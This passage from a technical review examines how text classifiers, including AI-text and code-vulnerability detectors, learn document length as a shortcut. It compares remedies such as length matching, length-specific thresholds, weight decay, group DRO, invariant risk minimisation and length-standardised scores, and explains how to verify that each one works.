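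Keeping only the lengths that both classes share discards training data. Amazon Polarity is so large that even the range of 70 to 85 tokens, used for 25% overlap, probably held several hundred thousand reviews. An insurer with a few hundred catastrophic claims could be left with almost none. At 0% overlap, the classes share no lengths, so nothing would remain. A narrow range also leaves the training set without examples of other lengths. The Amazon model trained on 70 to 85 tokens still scored 94.7% on reviews of all lengths, but sentiment is easy for a pretrained encoder, and other tasks may transfer less well.

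Restricting the range doesn't always remove the cue. Suppose again that class 0 is 60% short, 30% medium and 10% long, and class 1 is 10% short, 30% medium and 60% long. Both classes occur at every length, so the developer would drop nothing and the overlap would stay at 50%. Sampling equal numbers from both classes at each length removes the cue. If the classes are equally large, this keeps a share min(p₀(n), p₁(n)) of each class at length n. These shares add up to the overlap, so the developer keeps half the documents in this example. Restricting the range worked for the reviews because their classes had nearly the same length distribution before the alteration.

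Editing keeps every document and works even at 0% overlap, but it usually helped much less. On Amazon, accuracy rose about as much as expected from the increase in overlap. For instance, editing raised the overlap from 25% to 46% and accuracy to 69.2%, close to the 70.3% for unedited reviews with 50% overlap. The Yelp results were less consistent. At 80% overlap, accuracy fell by almost eight points even though editing made the classes' lengths more similar. Accuracy also fell slightly at 50%, although Baillargeon and Lamontagne conclude that editing helped both datasets at that level.

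The edits may have introduced a new cue, because they added words only to positive reviews and removed words only from negative ones. Learning to recognise these edits would not help a classifier on unedited test reviews. Baillargeon and Lamontagne did not test for this. Some of the irregularity may also be due to chance, since the results come from single runs.

### Matching lengths before training

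In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) compared detectors of AI-written text on two collections of answers to questions, HC3 and ELI5. Before splitting the data, they matched each human answer with an AI answer whose word count was within 20% of its own. This reduced HC3 from 46,726 to 46,210 answers and ELI5 from 30,000 to 28,578.

Baidya and colleagues call this step critical, but they report no results without it. If they used each answer only once, losses of 1% and 5% imply that the two classes already had similar lengths. The tolerance may also leave part of the cue in place, because every AI answer could be slightly longer than the human answer it was matched with. A length-only baseline on the matched answers would show whether this happened.

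Matching did not make the detectors reliable on new data. DeBERTa-v3, an encoder fine-tuned on HC3, had an AUROC of 0.876 on ELI5 but labelled only 57.3% of the answers correctly. It gave human answers an average AI probability of 0.85. Its scores still ranked the answers fairly well, but the usual threshold of 0.5 was far too low.

### False alarms on short Kazakh texts

A badly placed threshold can particularly harm people who write short texts. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, studied this problem in Kazakh, using 3,811 human passages from before the release of ChatGPT and texts from several language models. The prompts asked for about 150 to 250 words, but the models wrote less. The median lengths were similar, at 153 words for machine texts and 175 for human texts, but 18.5% of machine texts had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of human texts.

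Ozaman fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, and averaged the probabilities from three training runs. The detector separated the classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it flagged 7.6% of human test passages as machine-written. When Ozaman cut 394 of the human passages to their first 50 words, the detector flagged 24.4% of them.

Ozaman attributes this increase partly to the length gap in the training data. Adding texts from two Kazakh-adapted models, KazLLM and Sherkala, raised the false-positive rate on 50-word excerpts to 82.2%. This supports the explanation, because 64.4% of Sherkala's outputs had fewer than 120 words. But Ozaman had removed machine texts of under 60 words, so the excerpts were also shorter than almost anything the detector was trained on. The unfamiliar length and the lack of evidence in such short excerpts may have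 contributed. AUROC was still 0.998 among passages of 120 to 220 words, so length was not the main basis of the detector's ranking.

Ozaman then applied several remedies in turn. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Detector | Full human passages flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | 50-word machine excerpts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 7.6% | 24.4% | 99.5% |
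| Calibrated threshold | 0.8% | 1.0% | 67.5% |
| Script-augmented training | 0.8% | 5.6% | 95.7% |
| Length-matched training | 1.9% | 3.6% | 94.2% |
| Length-specific thresholds | 1.9% | 1.3% | 67.3% |
| Combination with Binoculars | 0.9% | 1.0% | 41.1% |

Ozaman set its threshold to flag 1% of 391 human-written passages kept out of training. It also used script augmentation because Kazakh is moving from the Cyrillic to a Latin alphabet, converting some training passages to Latin script and adding Latin look-alike letters to others.

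For length-matched training, Ozaman cut half of the human training passages to lengths drawn from the machine texts, and 15% of both classes to between 40 and 120 words. At a threshold of 0.5, these cuts lowered the false-positive rate on 50-word excerpts from 26.9% to 13.2%. At the calibrated threshold, the rate fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

Ozaman then set separate thresholds for texts of 50 to 99 words, 100 to 109 words and 110 words or more. The rate on 50-word excerpts fell further, to 1.3%, but the detector now missed about a third of the 50-word machine excerpts. Complete machine texts are often short, and their detection rate also fell, from 69.3% to 61.3% for Sherkala and from 48.2% to 45.9% for KazLLM.

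The separate thresholds account for most of the improvement. Without length-matched training, the detector with separate thresholds had a false-positive rate of 1.5% and caught 79.4% of the 50-word machine excerpts. Length-matched training therefore seems to have lowered detection by 12 points with almost no reduction in false alarms. On short texts, the detector with only a calibrated threshold also did slightly better than the one with both length remedies. It had marginally more detections and a lower false-positive rate (1.0% against 1.3%, a difference of one excerpt). The two length remedies therefore mostly reversed an increase in false alarms that script augmentation had caused. A repeat on the held-out development passages was slightly more favourable to the length remedies, with 1.3% of passages flagged when both were used and 2.3% with only the calibrated threshold.

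The last row adds Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models. The combined system flags a text if either detector's score exceeds its threshold. It caught more KazLLM texts (57.6%) but fewer texts from the four models used in training (85.2%, down from 98.7%).

These rates may not hold for carefully written essays. Ozaman, a native speaker, checked 52 of the human passages and judged only 33 valid, because others were broken or read like machine translations. Ozaman also chose the final combination after seeing test results.

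### Thresholds that depend on length

A separate threshold for each length can fully cancel a length shortcut if the score has the simple form c + b(n), where c depends on content and b(n) is a bonus for length n. If the threshold for length n is the score that 5% of negative documents of that length exceed, it includes the same bonus, so the bonus cancels and only content affects the decision. Changing the thresholds does not supply evidence about content that the classifier never learned.

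Length can distort false-positive rates even in a detector that has learned no shortcut. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, studied three detectors that need no training on labelled texts, including Binoculars. They start from a score that averages one value per token. An average over fewer tokens varies more, so more short human texts exceed a fixed threshold by chance. If the threshold gives a false-positive rate α at n₀ tokens, and human texts have the same average score at every length, the rate at n tokens is

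1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. For a 5% rate at 200 tokens, z is 1.645, and the formula predicts 36% at 10 tokens. Janga and Zhan measured 29.4% for Binoculars.

For a detector based on the average log-probability of the tokens, the false-alarm rate at 10 tokens was only 1.0%. Short human texts had much lower scores on average, which outweighed the greater variation in their scores. A single threshold can therefore produce too many or too few false alarms on short texts, depending on the detector.

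To set thresholds by length, Janga and Zhan compared each text with m human texts of the same length. They computed

p = (1 + number of human texts with at least as high a score) / (m + 1)

and flagged the text if p was at most 0.05. If the new text is human and comes from the same source as the comparison texts, its score is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. At least 19 comparison texts are needed for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate, and small samples give unstable thresholds. With 100 texts of 50 tokens, the actual rate for Binoculars ranged from about 2% to 10% across samples.

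Across 300 random splits of the data, the false-positive rate averaged between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length. But short texts still contained little evidence, and Binoculars caught 10.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens, compared with 21.6% at 50 and 59.1% at 200. Janga and Zhan therefore let the system return no verdict at lengths where detection is too weak. When they required a detection rate of 80%, it returned no verdict at any length they tested.

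The guarantee also holds only for the mix of texts used for calibration. At 50 tokens, the threshold for log-probability flagged 13.2% of human texts from Wikipedia but only 0.8% of those from a news collection.

Equal false-positive rates may be undesirable when length carries valid information. Bian and colleagues set a separate threshold for each length group in their vulnerability detector, which reduced the longest group's share of alarms from 76% to 24%. That group contains most of the vulnerable functions in the training data, so a reviewer following these alarms might spend too little time on long functions.

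### Weight decay and training by length group

Changing the training procedure can make a classifier rely less on length without discarding documents. Baillargeon and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises large parameters, on their LSTM. They expected a strong pattern in the content to need fewer and smaller parameters than length.

They first tried removing the length cue from random sequences whose classes did not overlap in length. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, as it should when the content is meaningless. When they added an informative pattern to the positive class, accuracy stayed at 100%. They describe changing 10% of the positive sequences, but then content alone could give at most 55% accuracy. They may have meant 10% of the elements in each positive sequence. Otherwise, the LSTM must still have used length. Dropout, which randomly sets inputs to zero during training, did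 not remove the shortcut at rates of 25%, 50% or 75%, and a smaller LSTM also learned it.

On Amazon reviews with no overlap, weight decay raised Reverse-test accuracy from 7.0% to 63.9%. The Gap-test score was 26 points higher, so the LSTM still used length. Baillargeon and colleagues also had to search for the right penalty, 0.045.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne later reported that weight decay could not remove the length cue in their own application. Weight decay may also do little for transformers at ordinary settings. Bian and colleagues trained CodeBERT with a weight decay of 0.01, and its scores for harmless functions still correlated with length at 0.85.

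Bian and colleagues also tried three training methods that group examples by length. Weighting the groups differently in the loss barely changed the correlation (0.86) or the length-matched AUROC (0.667, compared with 0.670 for ordinary training). Training a separate model for each group gave a correlation of 0.90 and a length-matched AUROC of 0.615. Each model could still use differences in length within its group, and had less data to learn from. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, reduced the correlation to 0.58, but the model also became somewhat worse at recognising vulnerable code, with length-matched AUROC falling to 0.623.

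### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the fact that a shortcut's strength often varies between sources. A developer divides the training data into environments, such as different years or regional offices, and penalises a model whose confidence suits one environment but not another. The usual version minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ × (dRₑ(w × f)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here f is the model's predicted log-odds, w is a number that multiplies all of them, Rₑ is the model's average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a small change in w would lower the loss in an environment, the model is overconfident or underconfident there, and the penalty is positive.

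Suppose length indicates the correct label for 70% of documents in one environment and 90% in the other, while content indicates it for 75% in both. A length rule fitted to the combined data is 80% confident. Its cross-entropy losses in the two environments add up to 1.00, compared with 1.12 for a content rule that is 75% confident, so ordinary training favors the length rule. But the length rule is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. With λ = 100, this adds a penalty of 3.84, while the content rule has no penalty, so IRM selects the content rule. A less confident length rule would have a smaller penalty, but making the penalty small enough would leave the rule hardly better than guessing.

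Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM in November 2026 on film descriptions labelled as romances or thrillers. They classed the shortest quarter of the descriptions as short and the longest quarter as long, and left out the rest. Long romances and short thrillers made up 70% of the examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. The reversed test set contained only short romances and long thrillers.

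They ran a similar test on news articles, assigning each of four topics a typical length range. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Training | Lengths as in training | Reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film descriptions | Ordinary | 79.4% | 20.9% |
| Film descriptions | IRM | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| News articles | Ordinary | 92.6% | 75.6% |
| News articles | IRM | 88.1% | 83.6% |

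On film descriptions, IRM nearly eliminated the difference between the two tests, but it lowered the score by eight points when lengths were distributed as in training. The size of the gain probably depends on errors in the labels. In a separate search over settings, ordinary training scored 54.2% on reversed film descriptions with clean labels, but 20.0% when Grunenwald and colleagues had flipped 20% of the training labels. The table's 20.9% is close to that 20.0%, so the main experiment probably used noisy labels too. With clean labels, IRM scored about 70%, so its advantage would be about 17 points rather than 49.

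They chose λ partly by its results on reversed data, which a developer would not normally have. But this can't explain the whole improvement, because on film descriptions with noisy labels, all four values they tried did far better than ordinary training.

A bigger limitation is that Grunenwald and colleagues kept the encoder, DistilBERT, frozen. They averaged its token vectors and trained only a linear layer on the resulting 768 numbers. IRM could change how much weight this layer gave to length, but not how the encoder represented it. Results may differ when developers fine-tune the whole encoder, as they usually do. A network large enough to fit every training label with near certainty has almost no loss in any environment, so IRM's penalty almost disappears even if the network uses shortcuts.

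IRM also requires environments in which the shortcut differs in strength. If length predicts the label equally well in every regional office, dividing the data by office will not help IRM remove the shortcut.

### Correcting the score for length

Bian and colleagues built a detector whose classification head receives length as a separate input. They could then replace a function's actual length with reference lengths drawn from the training set. Let f(z, L) be the head's output for code representation z and log length L, and let σ convert that output to a probability. The length-standardised score is

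s_std(x) = (1/K) × Σᵣ σ(f(z(x), lᵣ))

for K = 32 reference lengths l₁ to l₃₂. If a function would score 0.2 at a short length, 0.4 at a medium length and 0.6 at a long one, its average over those three lengths is 0.4, whatever its actual length.

Bian and colleagues tested the score on 564 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Repairs usually add code, so a length shortcut makes the safe version look more dangerous. They measured PairRank, the percentage of pairs in which the vulnerable version scores higher. Ordinary CodeBERT reached 41.9%. The new detector reached 39.4% with actual lengths and 59.4% with standardised scores, using the same trained parameters. On the ordinary test set, AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.806 and F1 from 0.229 to 0.193, because length helps to predict the labels there.

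Most of the improvement over CodeBERT came from training on pairs. Bian and colleagues added a loss that trained the detector to score the vulnerable version higher when both versions were given the same value for the length input. Without this loss, standardised scores reached a PairRank of only 39.0%. A version trained with the loss but with no separate length input reached 58.1%. Standardisation therefore mainly removed an effect that the length input had introduced, although it also helped reduce the correlation between score and length.

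Standardisation does not remove the information about length in the code representation z. In 133 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, Bian and colleagues padded the vulnerable function with comments from other code until it was as long as the repaired one. The padding raised CodeBERT's score in about 98% of pairs and the standardised score in about 74%. When a language model wrote the comments instead, the standardised score rose in only about half the pairs, so the text of the padding mattered too.

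### Checking that a remedy worked

Higher accuracy on the original test set is not enough to show that a remedy worked. After masked-word editing, the Amazon model with 50% initial overlap scored 77.2%. A model that showed no sign of a length shortcut could reach this score by getting 77.2% on both the Gap-test and the Reverse-test. A model that still relied heavily on length could also reach it, by getting 100% on the Gap-test and 51% on the Reverse-test.

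The original Amazon test set has similar lengths in both classes, but a developer's own test set usually has the same length gap as the training data. A successful remedy may therefore lower the score, as IRM did on film descriptions, and a developer who chooses the remedy with the highest score could choose one that left the shortcut intact.

The developer should instead compare accuracy on documents whose length is typical of their class with accuracy on those whose length is atypical. If the held-out data contain no atypical documents, the developer has to collect some or edit existing ones. Similar accuracy on the two groups is a good sign only if both are well above chance. A classifier that gives every document the same score is useless, even though it does not depend on length. Length-matched AUROC guards against mistaking such a classifier for a good one, as it did for Group DRO.

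A remedy can also teach the opposite shortcut, as reversed examples in a prompt did in Schoch and Ji's experiments. PairRank alone is not enough to detect this, because repairs usually lengthen functions. A rule that always scored the shorter version higher would reach about 86%, far above any detector that Bian and colleagues tested. When they increased the weight of the pair loss from 0.2 to 0.5, PairRank rose from 59.4% to 64.3%, but length-matched AUROC fell from 0.675 to 0.600. The more a repair lengthened a function, the more the function's score tended to fall, which suggests that the detector had started to treat shortness as a sign of vulnerability.

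Changing the lengths of inputs again after the remedy can reveal a remaining shortcut, as padding the functions did. These edits should differ from any used in training, since a classifier trained on masked-word edits may have learned to handle only that kind. For a system that raises alarms, the developer should also measure the false-positive rate separately for short and long documents.

These checks need repeated training runs. Across three runs that differed only in their random starting point, Ozaman's script-augmented detector caught between 32.4% and 99.7% of machine texts at the calibrated threshold. The checks also need documents that were not used to choose the remedy or its settings, because picking the best of several remedies on one test set makes the winner look better than it is.
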